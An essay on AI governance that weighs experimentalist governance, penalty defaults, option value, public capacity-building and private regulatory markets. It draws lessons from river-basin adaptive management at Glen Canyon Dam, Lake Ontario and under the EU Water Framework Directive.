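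Nicolaides and colleagues propose making the agency accountable for its reasoning instead. It would have to show how it considered the effects on others and explain its decision properly. It would also have to be open to challenge in court and, preferably, to regular review by its peers, because only its peers know enough to judge the explanation.

After a 2002 reform, EU telecommunications law worked partly in this way. A national regulator had to send the Commission and the other national regulators any draft measure that could affect the single market, and take account of their comments. The regulator could depart from the Commission's recommendations if it explained why. The Commission could still make a regulator withdraw a measure that unduly restricted trade, so giving reasons only partly replaced legal authority.

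Suppose two countries test the same AI model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. One runs a cheap automated test and finds nothing. The other pays experts to work with the model for two weeks, and they find a serious danger. The first country has broken no rule, but it now has to explain to other countries why it still relies on the automated test. Lower cost might be a good reason for a weak model but a bad one for this model.

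The method depends on the quality of peer review, and reviewers may share the same blind spot or go easy on a colleague who will soon be reviewing them. Sabel and Zeitlin accept that, without some outside pressure, participants could make only a token effort or present their information in a way that makes them look good.

### The penalty default

The outside pressure in their theory comes mainly from a penalty default, a harsh fallback rule that applies if the parties fail to cooperate. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in contract law in 1989. The seller of a spare part, for example, may have no way of knowing that a late delivery would shut down the buyer's factory. If the law makes sellers pay only for losses they could have foreseen, the buyer has a good reason to mention the risk before signing, and the seller can then charge more or deliver faster. The rule is useful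 because it makes the better-informed party speak up, even if most buyers and sellers would have chosen a different rule.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend this to regulation, with a fallback that all parties fear more than a compromise. Their main example is the Florence Electricity Forum, which the EU set up in 1998. Regulators, ministries, electricity companies, consumer groups and others met there twice a year to remove barriers to a common electricity market. When talks seemed likely to stall, the Commission periodically reminded the participants that it could use its powers over competition, mergers and state aid against them. The threat worked especially well on the charges for sending electricity across borders, where the companies could not predict how an imposed solution would affect them.

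Political scientists have a more familiar explanation for such cases, the "shadow of hierarchy". People negotiate because the government will otherwise write an acceptable rule, and they hope to get a slightly better one. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the Commission could not have written a workable rule for electricity. Competition law deals with single cases after the event, and even detailed legislation would have left gaps. In their view, the parties feared this fallback because it was so clumsy.

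That clumsiness may also make a threat hard to believe. A parliament could announce that every new model must undergo a six-month government inspection before release, unless developers set up a scheme to compare their safety tests and publish the results. If the inspections would deprive the public of useful products, developers might bet that parliament would back down. A rich developer might welcome a delay that bankrupts its smaller rivals. The default has to hurt every party whose cooperation the scheme needs, and the government has to be willing to impose it.

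### Power, hierarchy and democratic control

In 2012 the journal *Regulation & Governance* published a debate about a book on experimentalist governance edited by Sabel and Zeitlin. In *Experimentalist governance*, Eckert and Börzel (2012) introduced the debate as a discussion of the concept's theory, empirical relevance and legitimacy.

Börzel (2012), in the sceptically titled *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, examines whether the concept is new, how common the practice is, how it affects policy, and whether it makes the EU more or less democratic. Defenders have most to say about how common it is. *Learning from Difference* finds the pattern in more than a dozen policy areas, and a later paper, *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis*, argues that it persisted in many of them after the euro crisis. There is less evidence on its effects. In 2007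 Sabel and Zeitlin described the institutions as their designers intended them to work, and said that the available evidence did not allow a full assessment of how well they did work, which is what a government considering this design for AI would most want to know.

*Reflections on experimentalist governance* (Fossum, 2012) discusses how experimentalism relates to hierarchy. Members of the Florence Forum, for example, talked to one another as equals partly because the Commission could take action against them if they didn't. An international forum on AI that copied the meetings without any such authority behind them might get much less cooperation. A later book, *Experimentalist governance from architectures to outcomes*, argues that the shadow of hierarchy and the penalty default can work together. It also argues that governance without hierarchy often reinforces itself once it exists,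 which would make the threat of official action more important at the start than later.

Power also affects who takes part. In Sabel and Zeitlin's theory, new participants join when their views seem indispensable to a fair discussion. But the existing participants strongly influence whose views seem indispensable. If AI developers and government specialists set up the first round, they may easily conclude that nobody else understands the subject well enough.

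The democratic objection goes further. Fossum argues that judging whether experimentalism makes government more democratic requires more systematic attention to representation. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, is more sympathetic, crediting the approach with reaching goals that the EU probably could not have reached through its usual lawmaking, in areas where it lacks clear powers and governments reject a single policy. But Verdun ends by asking what challenges the approach poses to democratic processes.

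Sabel and Zeitlin conceded in 2007 that peer review is not democratic in itself. They claimed only that it unsettles established authority, especially that of experts. When experts have to criticise one another in public, none of them can easily pass off a choice as the only possible one. Citizens can point to what other countries do and demand reasons for the difference. Whether anyone does so depends on domestic politics, and nobody can if the reviews are secret.

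Their reply to the critics, *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), holds that experimentalist institutions spread as the problem facing governments shifts from ignorance to uncertainty, and that this shift affects accountability and how people should understand and organise democracy. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a parliament could simply write better instructions, but a weaker one to Fossum, because the people a dangerous AI model would harm still need someone to speak for them when regulators and companies revise how much danger is acceptable. A parliament could reserve that decision for itself and let the experiments cover only the means, but that would give up part of the fourth element.

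### Is the EU's AI Act an experiment?

Crum argues that the AI Act fits experimentalist governance better than it fits the Brussels effect. Crum expects other governments to borrow the useful parts of the Act and the EU to learn from those governments in return. This expectation is based on the nature of AI and its market, and on the text of the Act.

When the EU wrote its data protection rules, it could build on long experience with privacy law. AI raises wider and less certain concerns, from mass surveillance to job losses, so no government has a proven model to export. The markets differ too. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which helps a few large companies dominate, and a rule that binds those companies in Europe tends to spread. Most AI applications lack this network effect. Customers can swap one model for another, and a carmaker can adapt its AI to each country's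 rules.

This argument is stronger for applications than for the largest models, whose developers spread the cost of training across many countries. It also better explains why governments might diverge than why they would learn from one another. Crum cites a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the February 2025 Paris summit as evidence of shared goals. China and every EU country supported it, but two important participants, the United States and Britain, declined to sign even this broad declaration.

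This argument draws on the text of the EU AI Act, which sets few concrete rules. The Act bans some uses of AI, creates a register of systems and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Otherwise it mostly prescribes procedures. A company that provides a "high-risk" system, such as software for selecting job applicants, has to manage the risks, document its choices and essentially certify itself. Breaking most of these rules can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of annual turnover, but usually only after the authorities have examined the problem and given the company a chance to fix it.

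Crum also sees two competing strategies in the Act. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. One may eventually prove more useful than the other. Crum acknowledges that the EU may not have planned it this way, and calls the whole assessment a prediction, because in 2025 it was too early to measure the Act's influence.

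Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, read the same law in almost the opposite way, as traditional governance, which they describe as slow, static and limited to a small set of actors. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which did not fit the original scheme. Crum takes the addition as a sign that the EU is keeping its options open, but Reuel and Undheim think the timing was lucky, since the law might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had become popular after it passed. They want binding minimum standards that governments revise quickly, though they admit that this could bring weak oversight, uncertainty for companies and too much industry influence.

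Lawmakers may leave a term vague because they want to learn what it should mean, or because they ran out of time or couldn't agree, so vague wording alone can't settle the disagreement. Sabel and Zeitlin's four elements are a better test.

The Act does well on the first two. It sets broad goals (health, safety and fundamental rights) and gives companies a lot of freedom over how to meet them. It does worse on the third. Companies document their choices, but Crum describes no regular procedure for comparing results across companies or countries, and says that national authorities coordinate on risky systems only when a case has clear effects across borders. Comparing the two strategies doesn't fill this gap, because they mostly apply to different things. If harm from recruitment software fell while harm from general-purpose models rose, that would not show which kind of supervision works better.

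On the fourth element, Crum expects the EU to adjust the Act in light of experience, including from abroad. But for high-risk systems, the Act leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, whose procedure gives little room to rival standards. An open term in the law can therefore turn into a single documented method before anyone has compared the alternatives. Crum's reading would be much more convincing if the authorities published comparisons of what different companies and countries had tried, then changed the rules in response. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation for the open wording is that the law is unfinished.

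## The case for building public capacity before fixing rules

Regulators can compare what companies and countries have tried only if they have the information and staff who understand it. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should acquire both before writing detailed rules for advanced AI. A financial option is a right to buy or sell something later, with no obligation to do so. Similarly, a government that has prepared well can regulate later or decide not to.

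### Radical optionality

The essay starts from four assumptions:

- Within ten years, developers may well build "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems could do, what benefits and risks they would bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
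- Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists.

In a web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock add a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, especially with sensible governance. Without it, someone who accepted the other four could just as well want to pause AI development until the institutions were ready. In the main essay, they defend this optimism only as a rule of thumb, arguing that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run. They admit that this rule is almost as rough as the opposite one, which treats a change as harmful until someone proves it harmless.

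They disagree both with people who would leave AI to the market and with people who want strict rules now. They share some of the first group's distrust of regulators, and think that excessive regulation of nuclear power caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution. But hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes about as important to armies as nuclear weapons are, governments will intervene, and an unprepared government is likely to intervene clumsily and too harshly.

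Winter and Bullock disagree with the second group mainly about the precautionary principle. Its strictest form forbids anything that might be dangerous until its developer proves it safe. They object that this would block every revolutionary technology and that it ignores the harm regulation can do. They object less to the EU's milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting.

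They are not persuaded that the possibility of catastrophe justifies strict rules, because authoritarian states would continue the research and because advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both points are as speculative as the fears of catastrophe. Their historical evidence is a little firmer. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

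The plan is "radical" because of how much it would spend. The rationale for it is that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. This argument supports almost any measure that might help, so a government can't use it to choose among them. Besides money, the plan is limited by the number of AI experts available to hire.

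### What governments would build

Building public capacity starts with information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them give it to the government in confidence. Outside researchers can study what companies publish, but only a confidential report can safely include trade secrets or details of a dangerous ability. Some American states already require publication. A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have covered safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Once transparency and reporting requirements were in place, independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

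Whistleblower protection would bring in information that companies leave out. American law often protects employees who report a crime, but a dangerous model may break no law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing it without warning would probably have been legal. US railway workers can already report a hazardous condition without having to show that anyone broke the law, and a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would give AI workers similar protection.

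Definitions in AI law also go out of date. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the figure would have taken a new law, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner. But Winter and Bullock think the legislators probably added the figure to reassure small companies, and a definition that an agency can change offers less reassurance.

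Governments would also test models themselves and pay for independent testing. They would hire more experts than today's rules require and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the American body in law and expand it.

The last main measure is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model, and the government can't undo the theft by making rules later. The government would write voluntary security standards for AI companies and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.

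Several of these measures are themselves rules. Winter and Bullock would impose disclosure and reporting duties now and put off most rules about what companies may build or release.

Even so, an agency with more staff and information may look for reasons to use them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports transparency and public capacity, but warns that a government able to monitor closely how people use AI could abuse their rights. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and argue that the ability to test models well gives a government little extra power over its citizens. Their argument is plausible for testing, but less so for holding large stores of confidential information.

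### The economics of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when society should build on wild land. Suppose a government can develop a valley now or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. In the meantime, biologists may find out how valuable its plants are. The government can use what they find only if it hasn't already built there.

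Planners often compare only the average benefits they expect today and ignore the value of learning more later. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that such planners always understate the case for preserving a valley if they could have learned more by waiting. The amount they leave out is the option value of preservation.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same idea to business investment. A company that builds a factory today can't get its money back if prices fall, but a company that waits a year can build only if they rise. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. If *A* and *B* are the later benefits of developing and of preserving, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

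option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The first term is the value someone can expect if they choose after the news arrives. The second is the value they can expect if they commit to the later choice today. The difference is never negative, because a person who waits can ignore the news and do what they would have done without it. It is zero if the news could not change the decision.

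For AI rules, the costly commitment might be a compulsory safety test, because companies could not recover what they had spent on it if a better test appeared two years later. Waiting is more worthwhile the harder the test is to replace and the more likely researchers are to find a better one soon. It can still be a mistake, because the public may suffer more harm in those two years than a better test would prevent. Arrow and Fisher argued that planners should count the lost flexibility against an irreversible action, not that such actions are always wrong.

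The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann contrast the valley, where biologists can study the plants without anyone building, with an offshore oilfield, where a company may have to drill to learn whether there is any oil. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger. AI regulation involves both kinds of learning. Government experts can find out what a model can do without imposing a rule on its developer, but they can't learn how developers would respond to a rule unless they apply one to somebody. Under Winter and Bullock's programme, governments would therefore learn a good deal about AI models and much less about regulating them, so there is still a reason to run some trials of rules early.

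The same economics can favour acting sooner. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. A power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions can't recover the cost if the damage turns out to be small, which favours waiting. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and may permanently damage ecosystems, which favours acting now. Pindyck cites work by Kolstad showing that if a policy has no unrecoverable cost, expecting to learn about the damage faster is a reason to pollute less at first. If it has one, the effect of uncertainty can go either way.

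Letting an AI model spread may also be hard to undo. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies, and hospitals or banks that build their work around a system may find it expensive to remove. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a technology that nobody can scale back. Society learns about it both by using it more widely and as time passes. The company in their model may not care enough about harm to others, and the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. In this model, the company has to wait because a rule is already in force.

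So option value doesn't automatically favour having no rules. If a government could repeal a bad test next year but could never recall a released model, imposing the test would keep more choices open. Winter and Bullock can reply that rules are much harder to change than they look. How hard they are to change is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between statutes and agency guidance.

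### Regulatory markets

Governments could also get some of the capacity they lack from private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments decide what AI regulation must achieve and let competing private regulators work out how. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is at Anthropic, a company the scheme would probably cover. The idea dates from a 2019 preprint, and they made much the same case for urgency in a 2023 version of the article.

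Hadfield and Clark think current AI regulation has two weaknesses. Governments don't know how to turn broad aims into technical requirements, so they delegate the job to standards bodies, which the public can't hold to account. Relying on standards bodies worked for steam boilers because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about what counts as fair when an AI system selects job applicants. An ISO report offers statistical measures of bias, but Hadfield and Clark think courts and elected lawmakers should settle such questions.

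Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome for a particular use of AI. This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field has to hire one of them, but it may choose which one and may switch.
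4. The private regulator writes rules or builds tools. It might, for example, use software to search a car fleet's data for dangerous driving.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark consider AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would first announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, whose staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would then decide whether the tests of each company applying for a license justified high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to become more dangerous. At first the panel would have to judge what "high confidence" meant. It would reassess the licensed companies frequently and, over time, add more specific requirements.

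Competition would test several methods of reaching the same goal. In another of their examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition treats different groups alike. Three inspect developers' training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one asks jury-like panels of people to judge its results. Countries can license different combinations of these regulators. If all seven reported their clients' error rates in the same form, governments could see which methods worked and what each cost.

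How much a government could learn by comparing private regulators would depend on the harm. Car accidents are common enough to count, although a careful manufacturer might choose a strict regulator and make that regulator's method look better than it is. Biological attacks are so rare that five years without one would make every red-teaming company look equally good, including one with worthless tests. The government might learn more by giving every company a model in which government experts had already found a dangerous ability, and seeing which companies detected it. A private regulator also has a commercial reason to keep a successful method secret, so good methods might spread slowly.

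The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. If one regulator charges $2 million for a month of testing and another charges $200,000 for a weekend, a developer will prefer the weekend unless the government can tell that the shorter test makes the model less safe. Hadfield and Clark cite two historical warnings. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes.

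Their answer is that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency, never on whether they meet the public goal. A regulator that cut corners to win clients would risk losing its licence. Its rivals would have a reason to expose it, and the government might have only five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies. The theoretical model in *Both eyes open* (2023) gives this some support. In the model, a regulatory market balanced risk against overregulation better under uncertainty than direct government regulation did, but only if incentives were well designed and the government kept a strong ability to monitor the market.

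The answer is convincing where bad results show up quickly. It is weaker for the largest AI models because, as Hadfield and Clark accept, two or three developers may be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. If only two regulators remained, the government might hesitate to close one, since that could leave a major developer without a suitable alternative. Hadfield and Clark also accept that their scheme can't make up for a lack of political will, and that governments would still need technical experts of their own. A government has to build some capacity before it can judge which regulators to license, which is partly why Bullock (2026) regards regulatory markets as compatible with radical optionality.

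### When the rules would come

Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if the need becomes clear, but they admit that people may disagree about when it has. Companies that profit from the disagreement can always call for another year of study, while their products become harder to restrict. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023, and they use the figure to argue against a federal law that would block state AI rules without replacing them. The figure also suggests that a well-staffed federal agency could spend years waiting for permission to act on what it knows.

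In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser compare waiting for more knowledge with letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They would begin with imperfect rules and revise them, though they acknowledge that rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed.

Winter and Bullock reply that preparation shortens the eventual delay. A government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of handling companies' information, whether or not its parliament has agreed on any rules. Those who want stricter regulation can therefore support these measures and keep campaigning for more. This argument is persuasive if the realistic alternative is to do nothing, but less so if legislators would otherwise have passed a rule and can now point to a new testing institute instead.

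They also mention a better answer to the objection, the "if-then commitment", which is a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Parliament could decide now that developers will need permission to release any model that, in the government's own tests, breaks into a well-defended computer network without human help. Nobody would then have to win a new vote during a crisis. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier business research to argue that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if someone has a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision to make about using it. An agency with excellent staff but no legal power to act doesn't have that right.

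An if-then rule brings back some of the difficulty that waiting was meant to avoid, because parliament has to choose a test and a threshold before it knows which ones work. Parliament could let the agency update the test, and require the agency to state publicly by a fixed date whether the threshold had been reached and how it knew.

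## Did river basin programmes learn from their experiments?

The US government has used a weak if-then rule at Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River since 2012. When a tributary has washed enough new sand into the river below the dam, officials consider releasing an artificial flood to rebuild the beaches of the Grand Canyon. The rule came out of an adaptive management programme that began in 1997, and the programme's long record makes it a good test of the case for organised experiment.

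### How the Glen Canyon programme works

Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, generates electricity and holds back Lake Powell, which stores water for the Southwest. The dam greatly reduced the Colorado River's yearly floods. Most of the sand that once flowed through the Grand Canyon now settles in the lake, the water leaving the dam is clear and usually cold, and the sandbars downstream have shrunk. According to *Effects of three high-flow experiments on the Colorado River ecosystem* (2011), by the US Geological Survey, rafters camp on the sandbars, native fish may shelter behind them, and sand that the wind blows from them onto archaeological sites may protect the sites from erosion.

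The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Secretary of the Interior to run Glen Canyon Dam in a way that protects and improves the parkland around the river. A government study in 1995 found many uncertainties about how the dam affected the river, and proposed monitoring the effects and adjusting its operation. In January 1997 the Secretary set up an advisory committee, the Adaptive Management Work Group, according to *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dam.

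The committee has 25 seats. Six go to Native American tribes, seven to the states that share the river, and two each to environmental groups, the recreation industry and the buyers of the dam's electricity. Government agencies hold the other six, four of them without a vote. Under the 2025 charter, reprinted in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), the committee only advises. The Secretary decides how to run the dam and whether to go ahead with an experiment.

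### Sandbars

The 1995 study predicted that if the dam's releases varied less during the day, sand from the tributaries would build up on the riverbed for several years. An occasional flood could then lift the sand on to the banks. In 1996 the government released its first large experimental flood and formally adopted steadier daily flows.

*Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) reports that measurements up to 2004 showed the river usually carried new sand away before it could build up. Scientists therefore suggested releasing floods soon after the Paria River, a tributary just below the dam, had delivered fresh sand. The government tried this in November 2004 and March 2008, and the sandbars grew. In 2012 it adopted a protocol that allowed one or two floods a year when there was enough new sand, and it released floods every autumn from 2012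 to 2014.

This is the programme's clearest success. A specific prediction failed, monitoring showed why, and the government changed how it ran the dam, though not until 16 years after the first flood. Melis and colleagues report that the scientists learned quickly but the committee took much longer to weigh the drawbacks. Floodwater bypasses the turbines, so each large flood reduces electricity revenue. New sandbars soon start to erode, and a flood that builds beaches upstream may carry sand away from beaches farther down.

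A small computer model also kept the programme from running a bad experiment. Some people wanted steady flows that changed only with the seasons, because they thought these would be more natural for the river. The model showed that such flows would probably wash away much of the sand needed for the sandbars, because the dam had cut off most of the natural supply. The programme had also built a much larger model of the whole ecosystem, but it needed so many settings for each policy that managers rarely used it to compare policies.

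### Native fish

The 1995 study also predicted that steadier flows would help young humpback chub, a rare native fish, by calming the water near the banks. At first the opposite seemed to happen. Many young chub had survived in the years up to 1991, when releases varied widely, but survival stayed level or fell once the flows became steadier. The steadier flows did help rainbow trout, an introduced sport fish that competes with chub and can eat their young.

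From 2003 to 2006, crews removed trout and other non-native fish from the stretch where many young chub live, and more chub survived. The removals could explain this, but so could two other changes. Drought had lowered Lake Powell, so the dam was releasing warmer water, and trout had begun to decline throughout the canyon before the crews started work.

Melis and colleagues sorted the observations by river temperature and by the number of trout near the young chub:

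| | Few trout | Many trout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Colder river** | Fewer young chub survived (1991–93) | Fewer young chub survived (1994–99) |
| **Warmer river** | More young chub survived (2003–09) | No clear result by 2015 |

The first row suggests that cold water alone may hold the chub back, though it covers only a few years. There is no result for a warm river full of trout, and if chub do well in those conditions, removing the trout is a waste of money. Melis and colleagues considered waiting for the weather to produce those conditions, but preferred to warm the river slightly on purpose and leave the trout alone for a while, unless the costs or risks were too high. In Walters's terms, they preferred active to passive learning.

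Other trials were just as hard to interpret. Crews caught many more small fish during the low, steady flows of summer 2000, but fish are easier to catch in calm, shallow water, so there may not have been more of them. Young chub grew more slowly and fewer survived during the steady autumn flows between 2008 and 2012, and nobody is sure why.

The March 2008 flood unexpectedly led to a large increase in trout by clearing out old plants and snails and making more insects available. Anglers were pleased, but some of those trout could move downstream and threaten the chub, so floods meant to rebuild beaches might harm native fish. In *Using large-scale flow experiments to rehabilitate Colorado River ecosystem function*, Melis, Pine, Korman and colleagues (2016) judged that the chub had so far withstood every flow tried.

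### How much did the surprises teach?

Melis, Walters and Korman concluded in 2015 that none of the field experiments had yet shown managers unambiguously what to do. About half of the 1995 study's predictions about the new flows had proved correct. The scientists had no second Grand Canyon for comparison, and drought, trout numbers and earlier promises to deliver water kept changing the conditions of each trial. Walters also blamed inadequate monitoring in an earlier conference abstract, *Surprise and Opportunity in Adaptive Management of the Grand Canyon Aquatic Ecosystem*.

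They still consider the programme a scientific success because the surprises revealed new options. They argue that a correct prediction gives little evidence about which rival model is right. That is a fair point, but a programme that counts every surprise as learning can hardly fail. A stricter test is whether the surprise led managers to do something better. The findings about sand pass this test, but most of the findings about fish had not by 2015. Melis worked for the programme's research centre and Walters had helped build its ecosystem model, so they were partly judging their own work.

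Lawrence Susskind, Alejandro Camacho and Todd Schenk criticised the programme in 2012 for lacking measurable targets and for not turning what it learned into lasting changes in management. The flood protocol at least partly answers the second criticism, but later events supported the first. In early 2018 the committee promised a set of monitoring measures in its list of unfinished tasks, and the scientists completed them only in 2025.

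Melis and colleagues also suggest trying each option two or three times, and dropping it only if neither of the first two trials goes well. This would stop managers from giving up on a good policy after one bad year. But because the fish take years to mature, three trials of each option could take longer than most officials stay in their jobs.

### Floods that officials considered and did not run

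The government has run only three large floods since 2014, in 2016, 2018 and 2023, according to the committee's May 2026 minutes. (The Bureau of Reclamation used AI to write these minutes and warns that they may contain errors.) During an earlier period of low water at Lake Powell, the Bureau considered a 60-hour flood but decided against it because it would have lowered the lake by about 2 feet, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

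It also cancelled a possible flood in autumn 2025, largely because a lapse in government funding had left too few staff to monitor the results. This was reasonable if the purpose was to learn, since an unmeasured flood provides very little information. But the flood might have rebuilt some beaches.

By May 2026 severe drought had left Lake Powell about 24 per cent full, and a government projection had it falling too low to generate electricity by January 2027, according to Hansman (2026), in *What will happen to the Grand Canyon as water levels drop?* Warmer water also made it easier for smallmouth bass, which eat native fish, to breed below the dam. In 2024 and 2025 the Bureau responded by mixing in cold water from deep in the lake. Minutes from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) report evidence that this reduced the number of young bass. But the deep outlets have no turbines, so replacing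 the lost electricity cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025.

Most of the team planning the 2026 experiments wanted to release cold water again, at an estimated cost of $24 million to $25 million. The team was divided over a 12-hour flood in June, which would have shown what a small, short flood could do for beaches. Some members worried about low flows afterwards and about running two experiments at once. The Arizona Daily Star reports that an association of the utilities that distribute the dam's power had asked Interior Secretary Doug Burgum to reject all releases that bypassed the turbines. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) described the decision as a choice between conservation and electricity costs for customers.

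KUER's *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year* (2026) reports that the Bureau cited hydropower when it decided in August against releasing cold water. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reports that the administration decided against releases to help the Grand Canyon's ecology and recreation even though the river had met the scientific thresholds for them. Meeting the thresholds only starts a discussion, and the Secretary can decide against a release for reasons that have little to do with the experiment.

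Humpback chub were doing well in early 2026, partly because warm water had helped them grow, but the trout near the dam were in poor condition. Sand high on the banks was still declining because floods were rare and erosion continued. Scientists have known how to rebuild sandbars since about 2008, so more knowledge alone would not stop the decline.

The programme is also losing some of its ability to learn. After a budget cut of about 15 per cent, its technical advisers had to choose between monitoring the river, working on endangered species and keeping expert staff. In June they concluded that no plan at the funding levels they were considering could fully cover even two of these, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Work Group (TWG) Meeting Summary* (2026). They gave priority to endangered species, staff expertise and the most valuable measurements.

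### Plan 2014 for Lake Ontario

Canada and the United States manage some of their shared waters through the International Joint Commission, which they created under a 1909 treaty. The commission regulates how much water flows out of Lake Ontario through a dam on the St. Lawrence River. In January 2017 it replaced rules from the 1960s with Plan 2014, which lets the lake rise and fall more naturally to restore coastal wetlands.

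Two years earlier, the Commission had set up an adaptive management committee to monitor the effects of its rules and check the models behind them. The committee can only recommend changes. A separate board applies the plan from week to week and may depart from it when the lake reaches certain extreme levels. The Commission needs the agreement of both governments to change the plan itself.

Within months of the plan taking effect, Lake Ontario rose to its highest level since records began in 1918. It broke that record in 2019. Many shoreline residents blamed the new plan, and New York State sued the Commission.

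The committee could test whether Plan 2014 was to blame for the high water more reliably than the scientists at Glen Canyon could test what affected their fish. Plan 2014 and its predecessor were both largely sets of formulas for the dam's outflow, so analysts could simulate the old rules with 2017's rain and river flows. They found that the lake would have risen about as high, because the main cause was exceptionally wet weather across the region. A simulation is weaker evidence than a comparison with a second lake managed under the old rules, but the flow of water through a dam is much better understood than the survival of young chub.

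After the 2019 flood, the Commission asked the committee for a faster review of the plan. The first phase, finished in 2021, dealt with how the board should use its existing power to depart from the plan in extreme conditions, and the second considered possible changes to the plan itself. An experiment like this can also lose public support before anyone can measure its main benefit, because floods damage homes within days while wetland plants may take many years to recover.

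### Good water status in Europe

The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, comes closer to experimentalist governance than either North American programme. It sets one broad goal, good status for all waters, and largely leaves the choice of measures to each country. National authorities write a management plan for every river basin, carry it out, report the results and revise the plan every six years. The first plans were due in 2009.

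To have good ecological status, a river or lake must have plants, invertebrates and fish close to what they would be with little human disturbance. Good chemical status requires it to meet limits on certain pollutants. At first, "good" could mean different things in Portugal and Finland. In 2001, national water officials and the European Commission set up a Common Implementation Strategy, in which working groups of officials, scientists, companies and environmental organisations write non-binding guidance. The countries also compared their biological assessments of similar waters and adjusted the boundary between "good" and "moderate" where their judgements differed too much.

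In the river basin programmes, countries that disagreed about a goal developed a common way to measure it. Peer review defined only part of the goal, and the EU's Court of Justice also treated it as a legal limit on what governments could approve. In 2015, in a case about deepening the River Weser in Germany, the court ruled that a government must normally refuse to approve a project that would make a body of water deteriorate. A drop of one class in a single biological measure can count as deterioration.

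The results have been disappointing. The directive's main deadline was 2015, with extensions possible until 2027 and, in some cases, beyond. In February 2025, the European Commission reported that 39.5 per cent of surface waters had good ecological status in 2021 and 26.8 per cent had good chemical status. The ecological figure had barely changed from about 40 per cent in the previous round of plans.

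These figures make the record look somewhat worse than it is. A river fails if it falls short on any one required measure, so a country can clean up several kinds of pollution without improving its score. Many waters fail the chemical test because of mercury and other long-lasting pollutants that past activity spread across Europe. Better monitoring can also lower the score by revealing existing pollution.

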